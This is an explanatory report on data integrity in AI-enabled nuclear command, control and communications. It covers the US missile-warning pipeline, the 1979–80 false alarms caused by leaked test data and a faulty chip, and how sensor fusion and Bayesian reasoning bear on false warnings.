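# Data governance and information integrity in AI-enabled nuclear command, control and communications

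## What NC3 does with data, and where AI is used

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which a national leader exercises authority over nuclear weapons. It includes the satellites and radars that detect a missile launch, the centres where officers work out what the launch means, the aircraft and bunkers from which leaders can command, and the links that carry an order to a submarine. Data governance means the rules, roles and records that determine who may create, change, share and use NC3 data, and who is responsible for its quality. Information integrity is the trustworthiness of the information that reaches the decision-maker. Both have become more pressing as armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort, combine and summarise military data, because a leader with minutes to act on a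 processed warning has little chance to inspect the readings behind it.

The United States publishes more about its NC3 than other nuclear-armed states do, but most of the technical detail is classified and even the size of the system is uncertain. In May 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a short briefing for members of Congress, reported an estimate of 204 ground, space and airborne systems. By August the Service was reporting 250. The change presumably reflects a different way of counting, since 46 such systems would not be built in three months. In the article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 of the systems.

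Most of these systems also serve conventional forces, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Some missile-warning radars also serve as missile-defence radars, and the hardened satellites that would carry a nuclear order carry other military traffic too. A rule about "NC3 data" therefore has no clear boundary, a problem that also arises in the argument below over whether NC3 already contains AI.

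The Pentagon divides the work into five functions. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, summarise them from its handbook on nuclear matters:

- Situation monitoring: collecting, maintaining and assessing information on friendly and hostile forces and on events of interest, from sensors, field commanders, classified intelligence and open sources.
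- Planning: developing and modifying plans for the use of nuclear weapons and other forces.
- Decision-making: the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to execute, terminate or disable, while preventing unauthorised use.
- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces so that they stay ready.

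The list in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, is worded differently. In the version given in *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), the first function is "detection, warning, and attack characterization", and planning has become "adaptive nuclear planning". The newer wording makes the dependence on data clearer, because characterising an attack means estimating how many missiles are coming, from where and towards what, and software computes each estimate from sensor readings.

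All five functions must meet a requirement that officials call "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. Because the requirement concerns authority, it does not cover a fully authorised order that a President gives in response to a false warning.

### From the sensor to the President

If a missile is fired at the United States from another continent, the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the heat of its engine from high orbits within minutes of lift-off. Cortino and Murphy describe how ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile as it coasts through the middle of its flight. The whole flight can take less than thirty minutes.

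The satellite sends measurements of infrared brightness and the radar sends echoes, which a commander could not interpret in raw form. Signal-processing software has to separate a possible missile from the background, join successive detections into a track, and calculate where the track leads. According to Saltini and colleagues, the system automatically generates an alert at this stage when a heat signature or a ballistic path exceeds preset thresholds.

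The data then enter the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment (ITW/AA) system, which collates readings from the satellites, the radars and detectors of nuclear explosions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the system is meant to determine whether North America, US assets elsewhere or US allies are under attack. Engineers call combining data from several sensors into one estimate "sensor fusion". The results go to command centres, including the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where senior officers compare them with other sources before referring the matter to higher authorities.

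Software in the command centres then supports decisions by presenting options and their consequences, and other programs report the readiness of the nuclear forces so that nobody has to telephone the units. The President confers with advisers over secure links. If the President orders a strike, software can assemble an authenticated order, called an emergency action message, from pre-programmed parts. The operations centre of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command responsible for nuclear deterrence, can then send the message to missile silos, bombers and submarines through land lines, satellites and relay aircraft. According to Saltini and colleagues, this software processes information, suggests options and carries out what people have authorised, but none of it makes a launch decision.

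This sequence, from collection to the display that a person reads, is a data pipeline. The data shrink at every step, and interpretation makes up more of what remains. Millions of brightness values become one track, and the track becomes a line in a briefing. The time people have to question that line varies. Shanahan notes that a decision to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, may leave a few minutes, whereas in other crises leaders may deliberate for days or weeks. In slower crises, intelligence reports and assessments of the other side's intentions probably matter more than radar tracks, and they go through a longer and less standardised process.

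The United States protects the warning part of the chain with a rule called dual phenomenology, under which it bases its assessment of an attack on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo, so a single natural cause will seldom produce both signals.

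Accounts differ on where in the chain the rule applies. The Congressional Research Service describes it as how ITW/AA reaches its assessment. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert occurs only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, although they have just described automatic alerts triggered by preset thresholds. The descriptions are consistent if "alert" can mean both an internal flag and a formal warning, but that is an inference. Two limits of the rule are clearer. Confirmation takes time because the radars detect the missile later in its flight than the satellites do. The sensors are independent, but both data streams feed one assessment system, so a fault there could affect both.

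### Integrity, accuracy, provenance and governance

People often use "good data" to mean several different properties, and data can have some of them without the others. Suppose a satellite records a bright infrared point over a desert at 03:12 and sends the record to a warning centre.

The record has integrity if the centre holds the values that the satellite recorded, with nothing altered, lost or inserted without authority. It is accurate if it correctly describes the world. If the point was sunlight on high cloud but the software labelled it a rocket plume, the record is inaccurate even though every digit arrived intact. Provenance is the record of where the data came from and what anyone did to them, including the satellite, the sensor, the version of the filtering software, and whether the file reached the centre directly or through another agency's database. Data governance would include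 a rule that only one named office may lower the brightness threshold, and that this office must log the change and answer for any false alarms that follow.

The difference between integrity and accuracy matters most in practice, because a warning system can pass every integrity test and still deliver a false warning. Engineers can test integrity by comparing the data that arrived with the data that left the sensor. They can't test accuracy this way because they have no correct record of events to compare the data with. The best available check is another measurement, which dual phenomenology supplies.

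### Rules, classifiers and language models

"AI" covers kinds of software that depend on data in different ways. In the oldest kind, rule-based software, engineers write the conditions themselves. For example, the software might flag a heat source that stays above a set brightness for a set number of seconds and moves along a ballistic path. The same input always gives the same output, and an inspector can read the rule that produced it.

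A machine-learning model works differently. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand. During training, a program runs examples through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. During use, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model turns new input into a label, a score or text. Bad data can therefore do harm at both stages. Errors in the training examples can distort the parameters, perhaps years before a crisis, and errors in the live input can make the output wrong during the crisis.

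A trained classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "aircraft" and "flock of birds". A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and large ones have billions of parameters.

| Kind of software | Where its behaviour comes from | Data needed beforehand | Data needed during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | Conditions and thresholds that engineers write | Enough measurements to set and test the thresholds | Readings in the expected format and units |
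| Trained classifier | Parameters fitted to examples | Many examples, usually with correct labels | Inputs that resemble the training examples |
| Language model | Parameters fitted to predict text, then adjusted with further training | Very large collections of text, mostly without labels | A request, plus any documents or database results that come with it |

The last row matters for provenance because a language model's summary draws on both the documents it is given and information stored in its parameters during training, and the text doesn't show which parts came from which source. An analyst can trace a rule-based alert, by contrast, to a threshold and a reading.

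Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a second IST primer, that missile early-warning systems rely on rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result. They add that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning people can predict and verify. Their account of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, is less clear, because it describes them as both deterministic and improving with experience. A program that changes with experience may treat the same reading differently over time, so a tester would need to know which description applies.

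### The public record of AI in NC3

Computers have processed nuclear warning data since the 1950s, when the United States built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air-defence system that ran on one of the first computer networks. Open discussion of AI in NC3 is much more recent. According to Mishra and Reiner, the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly and included only a commitment to adapt new technologies "for information display and data analysis".

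The best-documented system is Pathfinder. It belongs to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that monitors the continent's airspace and warns of attack. C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (March 2021) reported that Pathfinder could combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Its developers completed it in little more than a year. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said his staff were already using it in the field, where officers had previously passed much of the data by telephone.

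The published evidence of Pathfinder's performance consists of a few results. In 2015 a man flew a gyrocopter into the centre of Washington, and no single system recognised it. When NORAD fed that day's sensor data into Pathfinder, it detected the aircraft easily. VanHerck also told reporters, according to Defense Daily, that about 98 percent of the data from the North Warning System, a line of radars across the far north of the continent, had gone unanalysed under the old methods, and that Pathfinder allowed NORAD to assess all of it. The head of the Pentagon unit that helped to build Pathfinder said that operators have about 12 minutes to decide when they believe an attack is coming through North American airspace, and that the common picture had cut minutes off the time they needed.

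These results show that the radar data contained useful information that had been missed, but they do not establish the error rate. The gyrocopter test replayed a known event, so the testers knew there was something to find, and the published figures do not include the number of false detections that come with analysing fifty times as much data. Pathfinder also changed how its data was governed, because it combined military radar tracks with readings from commercial firms and civilian agencies, each with its own data owner and quality standards.

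It is debatable whether Pathfinder belongs to NC3. Mishra and Reiner treat it as part of the early warning against incoming nuclear weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine also calls it "Air Threat Response" and compares it with the command system for the air defence of North America. Its documented targets are aircraft and drones, while ballistic missile warning goes through ITW/AA. But bombers and cruise missiles can carry nuclear weapons, and the same command handles both air and missile warning. Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* reported that Northern Command, which shares a commander with NORAD, has since begun moving to another AI-driven platform, the Maven Smart System, to share live data between commands.

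In December 2020, STRATCOM took part in a table-top exercise in which several commands tried out "AI-enabled early warning alerts of peer-level threat movements", according to an Air University account. In March 2025, STRATCOM's commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up human decision-making. He added that a person would stay "in the loop" for any action critical to informing or carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use. In March 2026, STRATCOM called AI "integral" to its mission.

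Two statements from 2025 appear to contradict each other. In July, Sylvia Mishra of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) said in IST's *Separating the hype from reality* (2025) that AI had long been part of NC3 and was already in use in sensors and early-warning components that feed NC3. In September, Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision-making procedures.

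Much of the conflict comes from differing definitions. Mishra's own primer counts rule-based software as AI, and by that definition NC3 has contained AI for decades. Shanahan does not define AI, but his examples are computer vision, language models and autonomous agents, which are all products of machine learning. The sources also draw the boundary of NC3 in different places. Shanahan lists surveillance sensors and decision-support systems among the "adjacent" systems, where he considers the use of AI all but certain. Saltini and colleagues count decision support among NC3's main subsystems. A trained model that combines reports for a commander in a crisis would therefore be AI within NC3 by their definition, but AI in an adjacent system by Shanahan's.

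Disagreement remains about intent, and Shanahan's wording is hard to defend for the United States. Cotton's March 2025 statement referred to opportunities "to bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Shanahan quotes the sentences before and after that passage but omits it. Hays reads the full statement as a sign of greater momentum towards putting AI into NC3, which is the more natural reading. But the reference to a gap also suggests that machine learning had not yet reached the core of the architecture. The 2026 description of AI as "integral" does not settle the point, because STRATCOM's mission is strategic deterrence as a whole, and AI could be integral to its planning, maintenance or intelligence work without being used in the warning chain.

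Saltini and colleagues go further and judge it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated into NC3. They acknowledge that much of NC3 is classified and that they had to draw inferences from the information available. Some of their evidence is weak. They cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with US nuclear laboratories, but those laboratories do research and look after warheads. They do not run the warning system, so their interest in language models is poor evidence about what software ITW/AA contains.

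Later reports are consistent with a more limited use of AI. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help* described an Air Force plan for a single AI interface to Minuteman III maintenance data, which are spread across some 60 disconnected systems. The interface, then still only planned, would be a use of AI in force management, the fifth function. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) still described the technology that detects and tracks launches in existing early-warning systems as "semi-automated". The public documents support three statements, in decreasing order of strength: rule-based software processes missile-warning data today; trained models process air-surveillance data that reach some of the same commanders; and STRATCOM wants machine learning in the nuclear architecture itself. None of these documents identifies a trained model in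 use inside ITW/AA, but if one existed, secrecy would keep it out of the public record.

### Other nuclear-armed states

Not every nuclear state's system resembles the American one. Saltini and colleagues, drawing largely on a 2019 comparative study, group Russia with the United States because both run vast Cold War systems that link hundreds of nodes on the ground, in the air and in space under a single decision-maker. Both have to replace ageing parts while keeping the whole system running. China has a much simpler system and little Cold War hardware to refit, so it can introduce current technology faster. If that is right, China could bring machine learning into its warning chain with fewer technical obstacles than the United States, but it would also have a shorter record of how the older equipment fails.

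India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under collective bodies. India's Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, and an Executive Council that supports it. In Pakistan, the prime minister leads the National Command Authority, and its Strategic Plans Division handles daily nuclear matters. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre and have less infrastructure around them, which raises concern about single points of failure. With fewer sensors and routes, fewer readings are available to contradict a false one. There is hardly any public evidence about the use of AI in these systems. Mishra said in the Institute for Security and Technology interview that there was little understanding of exactly how US adversaries were integrating AI, and that no international standards governed its adoption in NC3.

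## How false data entered the US missile warning system in 1979 and 1980

Between November 1979 and June 1980, US command centres several times received data showing a Soviet missile attack when no attack was under way. These are the best-documented integrity failures in nuclear warning, because the US government has declassified much of the correspondence about them. In the main American cases, the sensors worked correctly and the false data arose inside NORAD's computer system, whereas in the Soviet false alarm of 1983 the satellites gave the wrong signal.

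That system, called 427M, was in Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, states that 427M had 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions. It took in data from every warning sensor and sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland.

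The three posts depended only partly on NORAD. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts. Duty officers could therefore compare two displays of a submarine attack, one computed from the direct sensor data and one received from NORAD. The other radars reported only to NORAD.

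### Simulated missiles on live screens

On 9 November 1979, engineers were testing new warning software. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test called for simulating a third world war on an off-line backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages. Some of the simulated data crossed into the live system. NORAD's screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles, according to a 2020 posting by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Because 427M forwarded warnings automatically, the false attack also appeared on screens at SAC and in the Pentagon.

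The main account of what followed is a report by Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, to President Carter, in the White House papers *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the display was false, unsurprisingly, since the test was meant to resemble an attack. Matching displays at several command posts did not help, because they all showed the same data from one source.

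The direct sensor feeds exposed the error. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within sixty seconds, and NORAD's staff began to see them after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the NORAD display showed more than 200 on the way. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's duty officer had convened a Threat Assessment Conference, which is an emergency call among senior officers and is one level below the conference that brings in the President.

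Brown put the time from first alarm to firm conclusion at less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment, and says the data flowed into the live side for three minutes. The six-minute and eight-minute figures may measure different intervals, but the published documents do not reconcile them.

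The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a President would command a nuclear war, without the President aboard. Kimball (2019), writing in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, adds that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But Brown told Carter in his report that nobody had ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces. Brown had reasons to be reassuring, but a top-secret report to the President is better evidence than a summary written forty years later.

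### The story of the wrong tape

Software simulating an attack was running as a test of the 427M computers, and its output "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* repeats the popular version, in which somebody put a training tape into the warning computer by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that version a distortion and traces it to press reports based on Pentagon briefings.

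A recording of some kind existed. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed NATO allies, refers to a test tape and to part of a "recorded test scenario" that went outside NORAD by mistake. But the documents do not support the claim that an operator loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not replicate the failure of the Message Generator Recorder, the device involved. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

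Under the corrected account, the remedy was to physically separate test data from live data, rather than to demand more care from operators. That separation was missing in November, so the test equipment had a path into the live system. NORAD had already seen the danger. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate computer for testing, but that the request had failed for lack of funds.

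The first remedy was only a rule forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning beforehand. Brown told Carter that with this rule the Pentagon had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days, according to memoranda in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, during trials of a new radar site, a computer matched a simulated target to a real one and sent the result to NORAD. On 6 March a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position during a test, and simulated data went out as genuine.

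In both cases staff recognised the error quickly and no forces reacted, but these were closely supervised tests. A general was monitoring each one, and before the second the organisers had given every participant 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights and opened a telephone line between the centres. Two memoranda of 7 March differ on whether the operator in Australia misplaced the switch or received a wrong order from Colorado. If a switch setting could determine whether a message was treated as real, the message itself presumably carried no reliable mark of its origin. If each record had included provenance data, the receiving computers could have checked that data.

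GAO reports that the Air Force later spent $16 million on an off-site test facility, a working equivalent of the Cheyenne Mountain system, so that engineers could develop and stress-test software without touching the live system. The facility began operating in September 1980.

### A chip that turned zeros into twos

The alarms of 1980 began later in the process, after NORAD's main computers had done their analysis. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines were open. According to Hart and Goldwater, these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer called a multiplexer assembled them. When one of its 46-cent integrated circuits malfunctioned, the multiplexer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

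This small fault was dangerous because a line check and a report of a missile attack differed only in those digits. The software checks on outgoing messages were also too weak to stop one that did not match the analysis behind it. NORAD could not see the error, because its own display received data by another route and never showed a false missile, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter.

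The other posts saw different numbers because the fault affected recipients and fields at random. The table combines Brown's figures with those in a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980).

| Date in 1980 | SAC | Pentagon centre | Alternate centre | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | None | 9,000 | None |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then apparently 220 | None | None |
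| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | None |

Stray 2s explain most of these figures but not the 9,000 or the 6, which the published accounts don't explain either. Hart and Goldwater list one engineering analysis that identified the chip as the cause and several that ruled out tarnish on its pins. In July, however, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. The chip is still the best available explanation, but it may be incomplete.

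The May display lasted six seconds and led only to a technical inquiry. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and then, within seconds, 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Less than two minutes after the first figure appeared, the SAC duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. His instructions were to do so on any indication of attack, because bombers on the ground have very little time to escape.

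The display cleared and the crews shut down their engines. Then SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and six minutes later the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. A later display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed. Air Force staff told the Senate investigators that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different data.

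Even so, the episode lasted more than half an hour. The Pentagon duty officer convened a Threat Assessment Conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. According to a fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser circulated two days later (Brzezinski, 1980), the President's command aircraft had also taxied into position for take-off before an officer told its crew to hold.

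In his memoir, former White House aide Robert Gates writes that Brzezinski received a telephone call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles, and was within a minute of calling the President when he learned it was a false alarm. Gates blames exercise tapes, and in 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979. Kimball's date of 3 June 1980 is probably right, because the hour matches, the number consists of 2s and zeros, and a later Archive posting quotes Brzezinski's military assistant as having monitored the June conference call. If so, the false count that Brzezinski almost reported to the President came from the multiplexer.

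NORAD then installed a program to catch the error and returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. On 5 June, Brzezinski's fact sheet told officials that all testing and corrective work was moving to a separate computer. But when the fault recurred on 6 June, the lines to the command posts were still connected. The new program did not stop the false data, and SAC's crews started their engines again. SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert, although NORAD had reported within about four minutes that there was no attack.

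### Repairs to the messages

GAO attributed the June alerts to insufficient software checks on outgoing warnings. It reported that NORAD had added programs that track each message as it is prepared and confirm that what goes out matches what came in. NORAD also installed a display of everything it was sending to the other posts, and its commander now had to release every outgoing warning. Standard communications test messages replaced the blank attack warnings on the lines.

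The new format was probably the most valuable change, since a corrupted line check could no longer be read as a count of missiles. The tracing programs would have caught the stray 2s but not the simulated attack of November, because that data was already false when it entered the warning system.

Hart and Goldwater also report that NORAD strengthened its error checks with a cyclic redundancy check, an error-detecting code still in wide use. The sender calculates a short number from a message's contents, and the receiver repeats the calculation. This detects only errors introduced after the sender calculates the number, so the false message would have passed if the multiplexer had calculated the number from digits that the chip had already changed. They also report that SAC changed its instructions to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's figures with direct sensor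 data before alerting the crews.

The investigation also found that, before June 1980, nobody had kept a log of the times computers or communications equipment produced false information. NORAD's spokesmen could only estimate that this happened two or three times a year. By contrast, the Senate report counted 3,703 routine conferences in eighteen months over things that sensors had detected or changes to the sensors themselves.

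Responsibility for the data was also divided among four commands. SAC managed the sensors, a second command managed the communications, a third interpreted the data, and a fourth developed new equipment. Hart and Goldwater found no evidence that this division had caused the June alerts, but they considered it bad for the system in the long run and recommended putting the system's resources under one commander.

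### False events after the repairs

The head of GAO told Congress in September 1985 that NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the 1979 and 1980 alerts, but that "false events have not stopped" (Bowsher, 1985, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). His unclassified testimony does not give the number or causes of these events, so it cannot show whether the repairs had made them rarer.

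Bowsher also reported that NORAD and the other three posts ran different hardware and software and did not process data identically. The same input could therefore produce two different assessments even when no component was broken and no message was corrupted. The Air Force had recognised this problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later. In a follow-up report, *Attack Warning* (1986), GAO expected the differences to cause momentary confusion about the size of an attack, and left the details to a classified version.

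This undercut one of the clues that had helped officers in June 1980. They had distrusted the figures partly because the posts disagreed, but disagreement is weaker evidence of a fault when the systems sometimes disagree anyway. The planned remedy was standard missile-warning processing at all four posts. That would remove the discrepancies but create a risk of common-mode failure, in which one fault affects several supposedly independent components. After the June alerts, by contrast, NORAD had switched to a backup computer because its hardware and software were completely different.

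Many software changes took the Air Force 18 to 24 months because missile warning, air defence and other functions shared the same programs. The Pentagon had promised new computers by 1987, but by 1985 it expected them in 1992 at the earliest.

The investigators disagreed about how dangerous the original alerts had been. Bowsher said that US forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions", while Hart and Goldwater had denied that the country was in any way close to starting a nuclear war. The records support the senators in that nobody convened the final conference or ordered an attack. But they also show that crews twice started their engines because of false data, and the outcome was calm partly because no political crisis made an attack seem likely on any of those days.

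### What carries over to learned models

None of the accounts describes software that had learned from examples, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often a trained model would mistake a cloud for a missile. They are relevant to the equipment that handles a model's input and output. In June 1980 NORAD's main computer was right, and replacing it with a perfect classifier would not have prevented the error, which arose after the analysis. In November 1979 a trained model that received the simulated launch messages would probably have reported an attack as well.

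The repairs are harder to apply to AI models. Engineers could test the multiplexer because they knew it should produce a string of zeros when there was no attack. A program could also compare each outgoing message with its input, because the multiplexer was meant to pass the figures on unchanged. The output of a model that estimates or summarises is meant to differ from its input, so a simple comparison cannot distinguish a sound inference from a mistake.

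A trained model's mistakes may also be harder for people to notice. The June 1980 figures looked wrong because the missile counts changed erratically and missiles listed as having landed had caused no explosions. A trained model tends to produce outputs like those it learned from, so its false warnings could look as orderly as true ones. The simulated attack of November 1979 is therefore the closer parallel. Officers needed sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers to check that warning, and they could not have done so if they had seen only the processed display.

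## How several sensors are combined into one warning

In 1979 and 1980, officers exposed false warnings by comparing NORAD's display with sensor data that had reached them by another route. Sensor fusion software makes that kind of comparison automatically. It estimates what is flying, where it is going and how uncertain those estimates are. The algorithms inside ITW/AA are classified, so this section describes steps taken from open engineering work on tracking ships, vehicles and robots. The warning system may carry them out differently.

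### From separate readings to one track

The software first puts all the readings on a common clock and map. Each sensor must record when it made a measurement, because the data may arrive seconds later. A long-range missile coasts at roughly 7 kilometres a second, so if one sensor's clock is a second slow, two sensors will place the same missile about 7 kilometres apart. Sensors and programs also run at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose motion sensors may report 1,000 times a second, while its three-dimensional map updates only twice a second. Each part of the system uses the latest output available, which may already be old. A trained model could estimate a late or missing reading from those around it, but a display might then show the estimate as if it were a measurement.

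Next, the software decides which detections belong to the same object. If a satellite detects three heat sources and a radar picks up four echoes, the program predicts where each heat source should be when the radar sweeps and looks for an echo nearby. Older methods calculate the probability of each possible pairing, and some keep rival pairings until later readings rule them out. *NavEYE* (2026), which describes a system that matches ships' radio broadcasts with radar echoes, reports that deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) is more capable but needs a lot of labelled data and computing power. A wrong match is hard to notice because the merged track looks like two sensors agreeing.

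The software then gives more weight to measurements with smaller expected errors. The standard rule sets each measurement's weight to one divided by its variance, which is its average squared error. If a radar is typically wrong by 1 kilometre and a satellite by 10, the variances are 1 and 100, and the radar's figure counts a hundred times as much. Fixed weights become wrong when conditions change, so a trained model might do better, for example by giving an infrared sensor less weight when the sun is low. But the model might also discount the one sensor that is right, and an operator who sees only the combined figure would not know.

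To build a track, the program repeatedly predicts the object's next position, compares the prediction with the new reading and corrects its estimate. The prediction depends on the type of object the program assumes it is tracking. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, gives the example of an object that was in Shanghai an hour ago. An aeroplane must still be in East Asia, but a hypersonic missile could be almost anywhere on earth. A program that assumes a ballistic path will therefore fit one to the data as well as it can, even if the object does not follow one. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey of the field, covers work that applies deep learning to motion prediction as well as to detection and matching. Learned prediction could help track weapons that manoeuvre, but it could also fill a gap between detections with a plausible path that no sensor measured.

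Finally, the program compares the result with an alert threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real launches but causes more false alarms. A trained model can replace separate limits on brightness, speed and direction with a single score based on all three. The score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about nine in ten events scored at 90% are launches. The score also does not show which evidence produced it, since one very strong signal and two moderate ones can give the same score.

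Gammelli and colleagues note that some newer robots blur these steps or replace them with a single model that goes directly from sensor input to action. A warning system built this way might lose less information between steps, but officers would have no intermediate matches or tracks to inspect.

### What a second alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the chance that an attack is real once an alarm has sounded:

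P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". P(attack) is the prior, the probability of an attack before taking the alarm into account. P(alarm) is the probability of any alarm, true or false.

The figures in this example do not describe a real system. Suppose the prior chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in 10 million. Each sensor has a 99% chance of detecting an attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in an hour without one. The rule is easier to follow if one imagines 10 billion such hours, which would contain 1,000 attacks.

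| What sounds | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 10,000,000 | About 0.01% |
| Two independent sensors | 980 | 10,000 | About 9% |
| Two sensors, where a shared fault can trigger both with probability 1 in 10,000 | 980 | About 1,010,000 | About 0.1% |

A single alarm from a sensor that is "99% accurate" is almost certainly false, because attacks are much rarer than sensor errors. How much a second alarm adds depends on whether the sensors fail independently. If they do, the second alarm makes an attack about 900 times more likely, raising the probability to 9%. If the same fault could trigger both alarms, the second makes an attack only about ten times more likely, raising the probability to about 0.1%. A third independent alarm would raise the probability from 9% to 99%, but if the same fault could trigger all three, the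 probability would stay at about 0.1%.

The calculation also shows that, to keep even half of the 9%, a shared fault must occur no more than once in a million hours, which is 114 years. Engineers cannot establish such a low rate by running the system, so they have to argue for it from the design, by finding everything the two sensors have in common.

The prior probability of an attack matters just as much, and nobody can measure it. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack in that hour to 1 in 1,000, two alarms from the system with the shared fault would imply a 91% chance that the attack was real. False alarms caused by the fault would be no rarer than before, but they would be far more convincing.

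### How sensors stop being independent

Dual phenomenology protects well against natural causes that affect only one kind of sensor, but less well against common-mode failures, which can start in anything the two data streams share after they leave the sensors.

If the satellite and radar programs use the same code to convert positions into map coordinates, a mistake in that code will affect both. A shared timing signal can cause a similar problem. If only one sensor's clock is wrong, the sensors disagree and somebody may notice, but if both take the time from the same faulty signal, their reports contain the same error and still match.

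Machine learning adds a dependence between sensors that a wiring diagram does not show. An infrared classifier and a radar classifier may run on separate computers and come from separate companies. But if both were trained on launches generated by the same simulator, they may fail at the same time in unusual conditions that the simulator left out.

A single fusion model can remove the independence between sensors even when its inputs are sound. If a radar echo nearly always follows a strong infrared signal in the training data, the model may learn to accept a faint echo as confirmation whenever the satellite has already reported a launch. The display would then show two sensors in agreement, although the radar had barely contributed. Conventional systems can have the same weakness if a satellite alert tells the radar where to look and lowers its detection threshold there.

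Counting one source twice causes a similar error. Suppose a radar report reaches a warning centre directly and then arrives again inside a track from an allied command. Software that treats these as separate observations will calculate a 9% chance of attack in the example above, when the correct figure is 0.01%. Double counting also distorts estimates of position. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) considers two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, combining them reduces the variance to 0.5. If both contain the same error, the variance should stay at 1, because the second estimate adds no information. In the same way, merging one report ten times would reduce the calculated variance to 0.1 while the real error stayed the same.

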